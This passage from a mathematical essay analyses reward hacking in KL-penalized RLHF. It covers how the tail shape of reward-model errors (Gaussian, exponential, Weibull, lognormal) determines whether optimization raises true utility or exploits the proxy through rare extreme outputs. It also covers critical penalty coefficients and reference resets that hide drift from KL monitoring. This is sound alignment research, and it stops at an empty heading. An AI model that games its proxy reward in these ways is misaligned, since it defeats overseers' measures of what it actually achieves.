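This holds for every positive λ, so the expected reward can be no higher than the minimum of the right-hand side over λ. A light-tailed reward has a finite MGF for at least one positive λ, so the bound is finite. Setting λ = √k turns the bound into √k + ln M(√k)/√k. As k goes to zero, the first term vanishes and the second tends to the slope of ln M at zero, which is the expected reward under π0. This proves both parts of the theorem. For a heavy-tailed reward, the right-hand side is infinite at every λ, so the inequality gives no bound.

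The bound is exact. Hu and Hong (2013) prove in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if the MGF is finite for some positive λ, the minimum over λ equals the highest expected value over all distributions within k nats.

For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, ln M(λ) = μλ + σ²λ²/2, and the bound is

μ + k/λ + σ²λ/2

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = √(2k)/σ, and substituting this back gives

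E_π[U] ≤ μ + σ√(2k)

A Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ√(2k) attains the bound, because shifting a Gaussian by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats. Hu and Hong derive the same expression for a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables, as in a portfolio, and find that the optimal distribution changes the means but not the covariances.

One nat therefore raises a Gaussian reward by at most 1.4 standard deviations, 10 nats by 4.5, and 50 nats by 10. When k is small, σ√(2k) is a good approximation to the limit for any light-tailed reward with finite variance, because the mean and variance determine ln M(λ) near λ = 0. This is why the Gaussian and exponential limits were so close at 0.02 nats. At 50 nats they are far apart, because the exponential reward can rise by 54 standard deviations.

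The expression [k + ln M(λ)]/λ also appears in the Chernoff bound on tail probabilities. Under π0, the reward exceeds this level with probability at most exp(−k). Hu and Hong use this connection to translate a KL budget into a confidence level, so 3 nats corresponds to about 5%. For a standard Gaussian reward and k = 6.9, π0 exceeds 3.09 once in a thousand draws. Keeping only those draws gives a mean of 3.37, and the best policy with the same divergence gets 3.72. These three numbers are close together, but for the Pareto reward with index 3, the threshold is 10, the mean of the draws above it is 15, and the best mean at the same divergence is infinite.

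Rearranging the bound the other way shows that a policy needs a KL divergence of at least λm − ln M(λ) nats to reach an expected reward of m. For a given λ, this lower bound rises by λ nats for each additional unit of expected reward. Breuer and Csiszár express the smallest sufficient divergence as the maximum of λm − ln M(λ) over λ, which is the convex conjugate of ln M.

If h(t)/t tends to a, the MGF is finite and this argument works for every λ below a. So for large increases in mean reward, no policy can use much less KL per unit of increase than the one that relies on rare extreme outputs. For the exponential reward with mean 1, raising the mean by 10 takes about 10 nats with that policy and 7.6 with the optimal tilt. Raising it by 1,000 takes about 1,000 nats with that policy and 993 with the optimal tilt. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the argument works for every λ, so the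 KL needed per unit of increase grows without limit as the target rises.

### Earlier results in risk measurement

Most of this mathematics predates RLHF and comes from financial risk measurement, where an imaginary adversary replaces the optimizer and seeks the worst expected loss among distributions within k nats of an estimated one. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a related tradition in control theory, in which the adversary can change the noise in a system but incurs a KL penalty for departing from a Gaussian baseline. Breuer and Csiszár credit the economists Hansen and Sargent with proposing the KL version of the worst-case problem. They also credit a 2011 paper by Ahmadi-Javid with solving it by minimizing over one variable, although that paper did not address the cases where the usual solution fails.

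Several researchers worked out the heavy-tailed case at about the same time. In *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, Dey and Juneja (2012) looked for the distribution closest in KL divergence to a given Pareto distribution among those with a given higher mean. Exponential tilting can't produce one, because the Pareto MGF is infinite for every λ > 0. Truncating the Pareto distribution at a high enough cap and then tilting it does reach the required mean, and as the cap rises, both λ and the KL divergence go to zero. No closest distribution exists, because the divergence can be made arbitrarily small but can't be zero when the means differ. This result is the Pareto case of Theorem 1, which came twelve years later.

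Hu and Hong show the general result that, for any positive budget, the worst-case mean is finite exactly when the right tail is light. Hong's research group dates their report to January 2012 in its publication list.

Breuer and Csiszár prove the heavy-tailed half from the infinite MGF alone, using a cap and a tilt like those of Dey and Juneja. In terms of rewards, the expected reward under any fixed tilt grows without limit as the cap rises. They can therefore let λ shrink toward zero slowly enough that the expected reward still goes to infinity, but fast enough that λ times the expected reward goes to zero, and the KL divergence goes to zero as well. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to token-by-token policies and ask what happens to true utility.

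Glasserman and Xu (2014) developed a method for finding worst-case errors in risk models under a KL limit, and Kruse and colleagues credit them with an early hint of the difficulty with heavy tails. Kruse and colleagues explain why the exponential is the boundary. Let φ(x) be minus the logarithm of the reference density. For a new distribution with finite entropy, the KL divergence is finite exactly when the average of φ under it is finite. If the reference is exponential, φ is linear, so the KL divergence is finite exactly when the mean is. If the reference is Gaussian, φ is quadratic, so the new distribution must also have a finite variance. If the reference has a heavier tail than exponential, φ grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence can be finite even when the mean is infinite.

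A reward that is light-tailed under π0 can therefore become heavy-tailed under an optimized policy. The light tail of the base distribution limits the mean of the new distribution but not the shape of its tail. For example, a Pareto distribution with index 2 is only 1.19 nats from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

In risk measurement, an infinite worst case is usually a sign that the method is too pessimistic. Kruse and colleagues object that even the smallest KL budget admits models with infinite expected losses, which few analysts would believe, so they design other divergences to exclude them. This objection is weaker in RLHF, where the maximum is over policies that training might produce. Optimization could produce a policy even if it would be implausible as a description of the world.

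## What happens when reward errors are Gaussian or lighter?

If V and X are independent and both Gaussian, we can calculate exactly how much of the increase in expected proxy reward is true utility. A limit on expected proxy reward is not enough to determine that share.

### Two independent Gaussians

Because the errors are independent, the tilt acts on V and X separately, so we only need to know how it changes a single Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian density with mean μ and variance σ² by exp(λv) changes the exponent to

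−(v − μ)²/(2σ²) + λv = −(v − μ − λσ²)²/(2σ²) + constant

The result is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean that is higher by λσ². A shift of δ has a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²), which here is λ²σ²/2. Writing σ_V and σ_X for the standard deviations of V and X, we get

- a rise of λσ_V² in expected V
- a rise of λσ_X² in expected X
- a total KL divergence of λ²(σ_V² + σ_X²)/2.

Suppose V has standard deviation 1, X has standard deviation 2, and the KL budget is 10 nats. Then 5λ²/2 = 10, so λ = 2 and β = 0.5. The proxy reward rises by 10, of which 2 is true gain and 8 is error. The 10 nats divide in the same ratio, 2 from V and 8 from X.

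For a general budget of k nats, solving for λ gives

true gain = σ_V² √(2k) / √(σ_V² + σ_X²) = ρσ_V√(2k)

where ρ is the correlation between V and U under π0. A perfect reward would give σ_V√(2k), so the error multiplies the true gain by ρ. More error variance makes ρ smaller but never zero. To match the gain from a perfect reward, the policy needs 1/ρ² times as many nats, which in the example is 50 instead of 10.

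The table keeps σ_V at 1 and varies the error.

| Standard deviation of X | ρ | True gain at 10 nats | Rise in error at 10 nats | KL at β = 0.5, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.47 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 21.9 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 44.5 | 202 |

At β = 0.5 the true gain is 2 in every row, and only the divergence changes. At a fixed penalty, any loss of true reward comes from dependence between V and X. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizing a perfect reward with optimizing a flawed one at the same penalty and concludes that the loss of true reward grows with the error. But its exact formula for the loss contains the factor 1 − exp(λX)/E[exp(λX)], which has mean zero, so the loss is zero if X is independent of V.

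Averaging several reward models, a common defense against reward errors, also has different effects under a fixed penalty and a fixed budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards whose errors average out across models, the gap between the true reward achieved and what a perfect reward would achieve shrinks as 1/√n for n models. In the Gaussian example, averaging four proxies with independent errors of standard deviation 2 reduces the error's standard deviation to 1. This raises the true gain from 2 to 3.16 under a budget of 10 nats. If β is instead fixed at 0.5, the gain stays at 2 and the KL divergence falls from 10 nats to 4.

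### Other ways of optimizing the same score

The tilt reweights outputs by U alone, so it does not change the distribution of V among outputs with the same U. For independent Gaussian V and X, the mean of V at a given U rises by σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) for each unit of U. Any method that reweights outputs only by U, such as best-of-n sampling or keeping every output above a threshold, therefore turns that fraction of proxy gain into true gain. In the example, the fraction is one fifth.

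Gao and colleagues derive this share for outputs with a given proxy score. They note that if independent Gaussian noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. In their experiments the gold score eventually fell, so either the noise had some other distribution or something else was going wrong. In a simulation with independent Gaussian noise, Kwa and colleagues found that V kept rising up to best-of-65,536, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

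Policies trained by reinforcement learning may gain less than the formulas suggest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 base-policy samples per prompt to estimate the highest possible proxy reward at each KL divergence, on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to that limit. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

The amount of preference data sets another limit. In a model by Aouad and colleagues, every possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and the policy learns about these rewards only through M pairwise comparisons. The true gain is then at most

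σ√(2 min{k, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and all others look average, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. Once k passes ln(1 + 2pM), a larger KL budget cannot raise this limit.

The dependence on M was tested by training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score was close to a straight line in √(ln M) for both best-of-n and exponential tilting, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A line in ln M fitted nearly as well, so the square root is less certain than the logarithm. Either way, returns to data diminish quickly, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

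### Correlated Gaussians

If V and X are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, tilting changes expected V by λ(σ_V² + c). The formula ρσ_V√(2k) still holds, where ρ is again the correlation between V and U. Expected V therefore rises exactly when the proxy is positively correlated with true utility under the base policy.

For example, if the standard deviations are again 1 and 2 but V and X have a correlation of −0.8, then ρ is −0.45, and 10 nats of optimization lower expected V by 2. A proxy like this would be easy to catch because it would misrank most pairs of ordinary outputs from π0.

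*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes the same case under selection above a threshold. It proves that V rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that V has a larger variance than X. This condition guarantees that c is greater than −σ_V², which is all the tilt requires. The paper also shows that the correlation between V and U among the selected outputs falls to zero, and calls this combination "benign" because V keeps rising. The correlation falls because outputs above a high threshold all have nearly the same U. Under the tilt, the correlation is the same at every λ, since tilting a joint Gaussian changes only the means.

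### Other light tails and bounded errors

If the error has a tail of exp(−t^θ) with θ above 1, then t^θ eventually outgrows λt for any λ, so the error's MGF is finite everywhere. If V's MGF is also finite everywhere, an optimal policy exists at every β.

The tilted error concentrates near t = (λ/θ)^(1/(θ−1)), where λt − t^θ is largest. Its KL divergence is about t^θ, the surprisal of an error that large. With θ = 1.5, the typical error is about (λ/1.5)² and its divergence is about (λ/1.5)³ nats. If V is a standard Gaussian, the true gain is still exactly λ, with a divergence of only λ²/2. At large budgets, nearly all of the divergence therefore comes from the error, and the true gain grows only as the cube root of the budget.

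For θ between 1 and 2, doubling the true gain eventually takes 2^(θ/(θ−1)) times as many nats of KL divergence. The factor is 8 for θ = 1.5, 64 for θ = 1.2 and 2,048 for θ = 1.1, compared with 4 for a Gaussian error. The true gain still has no upper limit, but doubling it takes far more divergence as θ approaches 1. For θ above 2, most of the divergence eventually comes from V, and the error makes little difference to the gain.

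*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that no algorithm can exceed the σ√(2k) limit when the reward's tails are no heavier than Gaussian. It suggests looking for base policies whose rewards have heavier tails, which would raise the limit. This is good advice only if the heavier tail belongs to V, because a heavier tail in X raises the limit on the proxy reward but shrinks the true gain from a large budget.

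Bounded errors can do little harm even when they are large. Let V be a standard Gaussian and X be +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. A policy that produces only outputs with an error of +1,000 uses only ln 2 = 0.69 nats on the error. With a budget of 10 nats, at least 9.3 remain for V, and the true gain is 4.31, against 4.47 with no error. If X is instead spread evenly between −100 and 100, the true gain is 3.03. A Gaussian error with the same standard deviation, 57.7, would leave a gain of only 0.08. The harm at a fixed budget depends on how many nats the policy uses to seek larger errors, and when the error is bounded, using more nats on it soon yields little further increase.

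### Theorem 4 and its proof

Kwa and colleagues showed earlier, in their Theorem 4, that expected V grows without limit as β goes to zero if the errors are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded. The theorem's wording omits independence, which appears in the section heading above it. The wording also allows exponential errors, for which the limit is undefined.

The printed proof also has a gap. It splits the outputs of the optimal policy at the median of U. Since V is on average at least as high in the upper half as overall, expected V is at least

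½ E[V | U below the median] + ½ E[V]

The proof then assumes that the second term is infinite in the limit. This is circular, because that term is half of the quantity whose limit the theorem is about. Without that assumption, the inequality shows only that expected V is at least its average in the lower half.

The conclusion is true if V and X are independent and both MGFs are finite at every λ. One proof uses the slope of ln M_V(λ), as shown earlier. Another adapts a step from Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 6, which is about selection above a threshold. This second proof shows what happens to nearly every output as well as to the average.

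Choose any level c, and let p be the probability under π0 that V exceeds c + 1. Because V is unbounded, p is positive. The factorization removes X from the tilted distribution of V, leaving only the weight exp(λV). This weight is at most exp(λc) for outputs with V below c and at least exp(λ(c + 1)) for outputs with V above c + 1. Writing P_λ for probability under the tilt,

P_λ(V < c) / P_λ(V > c + 1) ≤ exp(−λ)/p

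The right-hand side goes to zero as λ grows, so almost all outputs end up with V of at least c. The few below c can't lower the average much, because tilting never lowers the mean of V within that group. Expected V therefore ends up at c or higher. This holds for any c, so expected V tends to infinity. If V has a finite maximum, the same argument with a gap smaller than 1 shows that expected V rises toward that maximum.

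### When the size of the error depends on V

Independence is harder to relax than it might seem. Suppose that at each value v of true utility, the error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s(v). The proxy is then unbiased at every level of quality. Averaging exp(λU) over the errors at that level shows that the tilt multiplies the probability of V = v by a factor proportional to

exp(λv + λ²s(v)²/2)

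If s is constant, the second term cancels when we normalize. If s varies, the second term eventually dominates, because it grows with λ² while the first grows only with λ. Strong optimization then favors the outputs whose quality the proxy measures least reliably.

In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard Gaussian and the error X has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. They state that when outputs are selected for scoring above a threshold, expected V returns to zero as the threshold rises, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1. Almost all high-scoring outputs have V between −1 and 1. Within that range, outputs with higher V need smaller errors to pass the threshold, so the selected outputs concentrate near V = 1. Under the KL tilt, expected V also approaches 1 as λ grows. It is 0.46 at λ = 1, 0.77 at λ = 5 and 0.89 at λ = 10,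 whereas with independent errors of variance 4 it would equal λ.

A small change to the example makes the limit zero. Suppose the error variance is 4/(1 + V²), which is largest at V = 0 and shrinks on both sides. Expected V under the tilt then falls from 0.57 at λ = 1 to 0.10 at λ = 3, and it approaches zero, its value under π0, as λ grows. Threshold selection leads to the same limit. These errors are unbiased and light-tailed, and their variance never exceeds that of the independent errors, but they eliminate a gain that would otherwise be unlimited.

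Dependence could therefore explain the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues consider it the likely explanation, because the open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

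## What happens when reward errors have exactly exponential tails?

Exponential errors are light-tailed, but they can still leave the penalized objective without an upper bound, depending on the penalty coefficient β.

### The critical penalty coefficient

Suppose that X is independent of V and that P(X > t) = exp(−t/s). The scale s is also the mean of X. Tilting multiplies the density by exp(λx), which gives something proportional to

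exp(−(1/s − λ)x)

If λ is below 1/s, the tilted error density is another exponential density, with the larger mean s/(1 − λs). If λ is 1/s or more, the tilted function doesn't decay and its integral is infinite. Since β = 1/λ, the critical penalty coefficient is β = s. When β > s, there is a unique optimal policy, provided that V's MGF is finite too. When β ≤ s, the objective has no upper bound.

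The change at β = s is sharp. When s = 1, the part of the objective that comes from the error has a maximum of 4.66 at β = 1.01. At β = 1, it can reach 6.9 under policies that never produce an error above 1,000, and 11.5 if that cap is raised to 100,000. At β = 0.99, it can reach 14.5 and 1,005 under the same two caps.

How often the errors occur makes no difference to the critical coefficient. Suppose 99.9% of outputs have no error and the rest have exponential errors with scale 10. The mean error under π0 is only 0.01, but the critical coefficient is 10. The mean error under the optimal policy is 0.04 at β = 20, 1.2 at β = 11, 93 at β = 10.1 and about 5,000 at β = 10.01. Someone who tests β = 20 and then halves it would have had almost no warning. (In a finite sample of outputs every average is finite, but a matching threshold marks where a few outputs take most of the weight.)

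### A ceiling on the true gain

Let the error X have scale 1 and let V be an independent standard Gaussian. The tilt raises expected V by 1/β and gives X a mean of β/(β − 1). At β = 1.25, the mean error is 5, the gain in V is 0.8, and the KL divergence is 2.7 nats. At β = 1.01, the mean error is 101, the gain in V is 0.99, and the KL divergence is about 96 nats. The best policy for any finite KL budget is a tilt with β above 1, so the gain in V stays below 1 however large the budget is.

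The ceiling comes from how little a high score reveals about V. Among outputs with proxy reward u, the density of V is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)), for v below u

This is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off above u. The score affects only the cutoff, which hardly matters once u is large. Expected V is 0.20 at a score of 1, 0.94 at a score of 3 and 0.9999 at a score of 5. An output that scores 500 is almost no better on average than one that scores 5, because an error one unit larger is e times rarer, however large the error already is.

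Expected V is below 1 at every score, so the ceiling applies to any method that reweights outputs by U alone, including best-of-n. Some methods get close to the ceiling with much less KL divergence than the tilt. Keeping only outputs that score above 3 takes 2.5 nats and gives a true gain of 0.98. A tilt with the same KL divergence has a higher expected proxy reward (5.5 against 4.0) but a true gain of only 0.79, and it would need about 56 nats to reach 0.98. The tilt raises expected U the most for a given KL divergence, but here most of that divergence goes to scores so high that further increases provide no more information about V.

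This case falls between two theorems about selection above a threshold, Theorems 5 and 6 of Kwa and colleagues, which appeared earlier in the online appendix *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023). In Theorem 5, the true gain goes to zero as the threshold rises if the error is subexponential and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's. In Theorem 6, expected V grows without limit if V is unbounded and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. For an exponential error that ratio is always exp(−1/s), so neither theorem applies. The calculation above shows that the gain tends to 1.

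For a Gaussian V with standard deviation σ_V, the ceiling is σ_V²/s, which can be too high to matter. For example, with σ_V = 1 and s = 0.1, the ceiling is 10, and a budget of 10 nats gives a true gain of 4.4, almost as much as a perfect reward would.

The ceiling also depends on the tail of V. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) considers V and X with tails like exp(−x^θ) and plots the contours of their joint density. When θ is above 1, the contours are convex, and a high total V + X is most likely to come from moderate values of both. When θ is below 1, the contours are concave, and nearly all of a high total comes from one of the two. At θ = 1, the boundary between these cases, the contours are straight lines.

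If V and X are both exponential with the same scale, every split of a given score between them is equally likely. On average, half of the score is true utility, so the gain in true utility has no upper limit. If V has a scale r smaller than X's scale s, the mean of V can rise only from r to rs/(s − r). With s = 1, that limit is 1 for r = 0.5 and 9 for r = 0.9. If V has the larger scale, V's scale determines the critical coefficient, and the mean error is bounded instead.

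### The KL cost of a larger error

To raise the mean of an exponential error from 1 to m, the tilt replaces the density exp(−x) with (1/m) exp(−x/m). The log-ratio of the new density to the old one is

(1 − 1/m)x − ln m

Under the new density the average of x is m, so the KL divergence is

m − 1 − ln m

No policy can reach the same mean error with less, since a tilt always reaches its mean with the smallest divergence.

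For small increases in mean error, this KL divergence is close to the Gaussian one, as it is for any light-tailed error. For large increases, each further unit of mean error requires about 1 − 1/m nats, which never exceeds 1, whereas for a Gaussian error the amount per unit grows without limit. Raising the mean by 100 requires about 95 nats if the error is exponential and 5,000 if it is Gaussian.

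The table compares the two kinds of error when V is a standard Gaussian and X has a standard deviation of 1. When X is Gaussian, the error and the true utility both grow in proportion to the square root of the budget.

| KL budget, in nats | Rise in exponential error | True gain | Rise in Gaussian error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 0.92 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
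| 100 | 104 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,006 | 0.999 | 32 | 32 |

A general bound by Mroueh covers both small and large budgets. It applies to "sub-gamma" rewards, for which the logarithm of the MGF, after subtracting the mean from the reward, is at most σ²λ²/[2(1 − cλ)]. With k nats, the expected reward of such a policy can rise by at most

√(2σ²k) + ck

An exponential variable with mean 1 satisfies the condition with σ = c = 1. The square-root term is larger below 2 nats, and the linear term is larger above 2 nats. At 10 nats the bound is 14.5, while the largest possible rise for this variable is 12.6.

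### Exponential tails with polynomial factors

Few distributions have an exactly exponential tail. Suppose instead that the error has a density proportional to x^(−a) exp(−x) for x above 1. The critical coefficient is still 1, because the power of x changes too slowly to matter at any other β. At β = 1, the tilt cancels the exponential and leaves x^(−a). As in the earlier examples with exp(−t)/t² and exp(−t)/t³, an optimal policy then exists only if a > 2. If 1 < a ≤ 2, the objective has a finite upper limit that no policy attains. If a ≤ 1, the objective is unbounded.

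Statisticians call a family of tilted distributions "steep" if its mean goes to infinity as λ approaches the edge of the range where the MGF is finite. The pure exponential is steep, but the density above is not when a is more than 2. *Non-Steepness and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2023) applies this distinction to Gaussians restricted to a region.

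When a = 3 and V is again standard Gaussian, the mean error is 1.35 under π0, 1.94 at β = 1.01 and 2 at β = 1. With a pure exponential error, it would be 101 at β = 1.01. The optimal policy therefore looks harmless down to the critical coefficient, β = 1, but the objective is unbounded at any lower β.

The policy at β = 1 has a true gain of exactly 1 and uses 0.98 nats, 0.50 on V and 0.48 on X. With a budget of 10 nats, policies can spend the rest on tiny chances of enormous rewards, as in the exceptional case that Breuer and Csiszár worked out. An identity that Dymetman derives for arbitrary distributions gives the exchange rate. Writing π_c for the tilt at the critical coefficient, any policy π with a finite expected reward and a finite KL divergence from π0 satisfies

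KL(π‖π0) = KL(π_c‖π0) + KL(π‖π_c) + (E_π[U] − E_c[U])/β

where E_c is the expectation under π_c and β is the critical coefficient. The last term charges 1/β nats for each extra unit of reward. The middle term can be almost zero, because under π_c the error has a power-law tail, so the construction from Theorem 1 raises the mean by any amount with hardly any divergence from π_c.

The remaining 9.02 nats can therefore add almost 9.02 to the expected proxy reward. A policy does this by following π_c nearly all the time and producing an error above some very large t with a probability of about 9/t. The true gain stays at about 1, all of it from the first nat of the budget, because the extreme outputs are too rare to affect expected V.

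### Repeated rounds of training

Training with a penalty above the critical coefficient can still pass the threshold if it resets the reference, replacing the old reference in the KL penalty with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, the first gives a policy proportional to π0 exp(U/β), and the second multiplies this by exp(U/β) again, giving a policy proportional to π0 exp(2U/β). In general, k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k.

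With an exponential error of scale 1, two rounds at β = 2 therefore reach the critical coefficient. The first round looks safe because it raises the mean error from 1 to 2 and uses 0.43 nats of KL divergence. But it also doubles the error's scale to 2 under the new reference, which raises the critical coefficient for the next round to 2. Since β is also 2, the second round has no optimal policy.

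A stronger penalty only delays this. At β = 10, the first nine rounds have optimal policies and the tenth does not. After nine rounds, the mean error is 10 and the true gain is 0.9. Each round's KL divergence from its own reference is at most 0.31 nats, and the nine divergences total 0.57 nats, but the ninth policy's divergence from π0 is 7.1 nats. Monitoring only the divergence from the latest reference would miss most of the movement.

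If the tail is lighter than exponential, an optimum exists at every β, so resets can't cross a threshold. If the error is purely exponential, replacing the fixed β with a KL budget for each round would also guarantee an optimum in every round, although the mean error would keep growing.

### Reference resets in experiments

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same equivalence between k rounds and a single round at β/k in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They test it on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human judgment.

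One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and another used β = 0.06 with no resets. The formula predicts that the two runs match after five rounds. At step 1,200, after six rounds, they had roughly similar proxy rewards, much as the theory predicts. The run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward.

If both runs had reached their optima, they would have produced nearly the same policy and the same gold reward. So at least one of them was some distance from its tilt, though their similar proxy rewards didn't show it. Lowering β didn't reproduce the benefit of resets, since no fixed β matched them for a model with 1 billion parameters. The gold model preferred that model's summaries to the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% without.

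Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference but using β/i in round i, which has the same optimum as resetting the reference every round. This did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. They attribute the difference to the path of training. Within each round, the reward levels off first. With further training, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters affect the reward less. The reward model was more accurate there. With resets, the next round's penalty keeps the policy near that region, while a penalty measured from π0 doesn't.

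The advantage of resets varied by task and model. On the summarization task, resets helped three of four models by 8 to 16 percentage points and made almost no difference to the fourth. On a set of general instructions, they did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and slightly worse for two.

These experiments don't test the exponential threshold, because they don't establish what kind of tail the reward errors had. They do show that a real run can end up with a better policy than its proxy reward and the formula for the optimum suggest. A run that crosses the critical coefficient would not reach infinite reward, since it takes a limited number of steps, but there would no longer be an optimum to limit how far further training could push the error.

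## What if every moment of the error is finite but the moment-generating function is not?

No β gives an optimal policy when the errors are lognormal, or Weibull with a shape θ below 1. These errors can look safe because all their moments are finite. With exponential errors, any β above the scale of the error gives an optimal policy.

### Finite moments and an infinite MGF

A Weibull variable with scale 1 and shape ½ has the density exp(−√x)/(2√x). To get its nth moment, we multiply the density by x^n and integrate. Since x^n = exp(n ln x), the exponent becomes n ln x − √x. The square root eventually outgrows any multiple of the logarithm, so the integral is finite for every n. To get the MGF at λ > 0, we multiply by exp(λx) instead, and the exponent becomes λx − √x. This is positive once x exceeds 1/λ² and then grows without limit, so the integral is infinite. For λ = 0.01, the exponent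 turns positive at x = 10,000. A smaller λ moves that point further out, but the integral is still infinite.

The standard lognormal density is exp(−(ln x)²/2)/(x√(2π)). Every moment is finite because (ln x)²/2 outgrows n ln x for every n, but the moment-generating function is infinite for every positive λ because λx outgrows (ln x)²/2.

We can also see the failure in the moments themselves. Expanding exp(λX) as a power series gives

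M(λ) = Σ λ^n E[X^n]/n!

so the MGF is finite for some positive λ only if E[X^n]/n! grows no faster than geometrically. For an exponential variable with mean 1, E[X^n] is exactly n!, and the series is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which converges for λ below 1. For the Weibull variable with shape ½, E[X^n] is (2n)!, and for the standard lognormal it is exp(n²/2). Both grow too fast. In the Weibull series with λ = 0.01, the terms shrink until n = 25 and then grow forever.

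Dymetman's formula for the optimal policy requires E[exp(U/β)] to be finite, and this condition therefore fails at every β. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues assumes only a heavy tail and a finite mean, so it covers these errors too. A finite variance, or even a finite hundredth moment, gives no protection under a KL penalty.

The table shows the KL divergence, in nats, needed to add 10 to the mean by giving outputs above t a total probability of 10/t, as in the proof of Theorem 1. All the variables have scale 1.

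| Threshold t | Lognormal | Weibull, shape ½ | Weibull, shape 0.9 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 5.98 | 9.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 3.97 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 2.51 | 10.00 |
| 10^20 | 10^(−16) | 10^(−9) | 0.10 | 10.00 |

The lognormal variable has a standard deviation of only 2.2. For a light-tailed reward with the same standard deviation, the small-budget approximation σ√(2k) would give a largest possible rise of about 0.6 for a budget of 0.04 nats.

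### Tails that are barely heavy

The Weibull variable with shape 0.9 is heavy-tailed, and the theorem applies to it. But its h(t)/t equals t^(−0.1). This ratio halves only when t grows by a factor of 1,024, and it falls to 0.01 only at t = 10^20. A policy that used this threshold to add 10 to the mean would produce an extreme output once in 10^19 attempts, which is too rare for anyone to observe.

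How large must the errors get before they overwhelm a given penalty? A policy that produces only outputs with errors above t has a mean error above t and a KL divergence of h(t). This is worth more than the penalty when t exceeds βh(t), which for a Weibull error means

t > β^(1/(1−θ))

With β = 2, the threshold is 4 for shape ½ and 1,024 for shape 0.9. With β = 10, it is 100 for shape ½ and ten billion for shape 0.9. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a finite context window can't have a truly heavy-tailed reward, so they call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches "sufficiently large values" and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The formula gives an idea of how large those values must be, which depends strongly on θ. If no error exceeds 1,000, errors above any given level are no more common with shape 0.9 than with an exponential distribution of scale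 2, so any β comfortably above 2 limits their effect.

Such a tail would be very hard to tell from an exponential one by sampling. A Weibull variable with shape 0.9 exceeds 8.6 once in a thousand draws, 18.5 once in a million and 29.0 once in a billion. These thresholds rise by 9.9 and then 10.5, whereas those of an exponential variable would rise by equal amounts. Someone with a million draws could reasonably fit an exponential tail with a scale of about 1.4 and conclude that β = 2 is safe. That conclusion is wrong because of errors above 1,024, where the surprisal is at least 512 nats.

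Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, classifies tails by a shape parameter that doesn't distinguish between the two sides of this boundary. The parameter is zero for tails that decay roughly like exp(−t^α), for any positive α (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016, *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*). A Gaussian and a Weibull with shape ½ therefore fall in the same class, although the Gaussian's tail is lighter than exponential and the Weibull's is heavier.

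The Hill estimator, which estimates the same parameter from the logarithms of the largest observations, has the same problem. It stabilizes at a positive value only for power-law tails. For a Weibull variable with shape ½, its expected value falls from 0.37 when we use the top 1% of draws to 0.20 when we use the top 0.01%. For an exponential variable it falls from 0.18 to 0.10, and both values go to zero as the fraction shrinks. Kwa and colleagues applied the estimator to scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. They reasoned that the estimate should stabilize if the tail is heavy. It didn't, but that doesn't rule out a heavy tail like the Weibull's.

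Their exponential probability plot is better evidence. It compares the sorted scores with those expected from an exponential distribution, so a heavier tail bends the plot upward. For Llama's texts it bent downward, which suggests a light tail. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the plot was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. In any case, a sample of 16,000 covers surprisals only up to about 10 nats.

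### How fast the true gain fades

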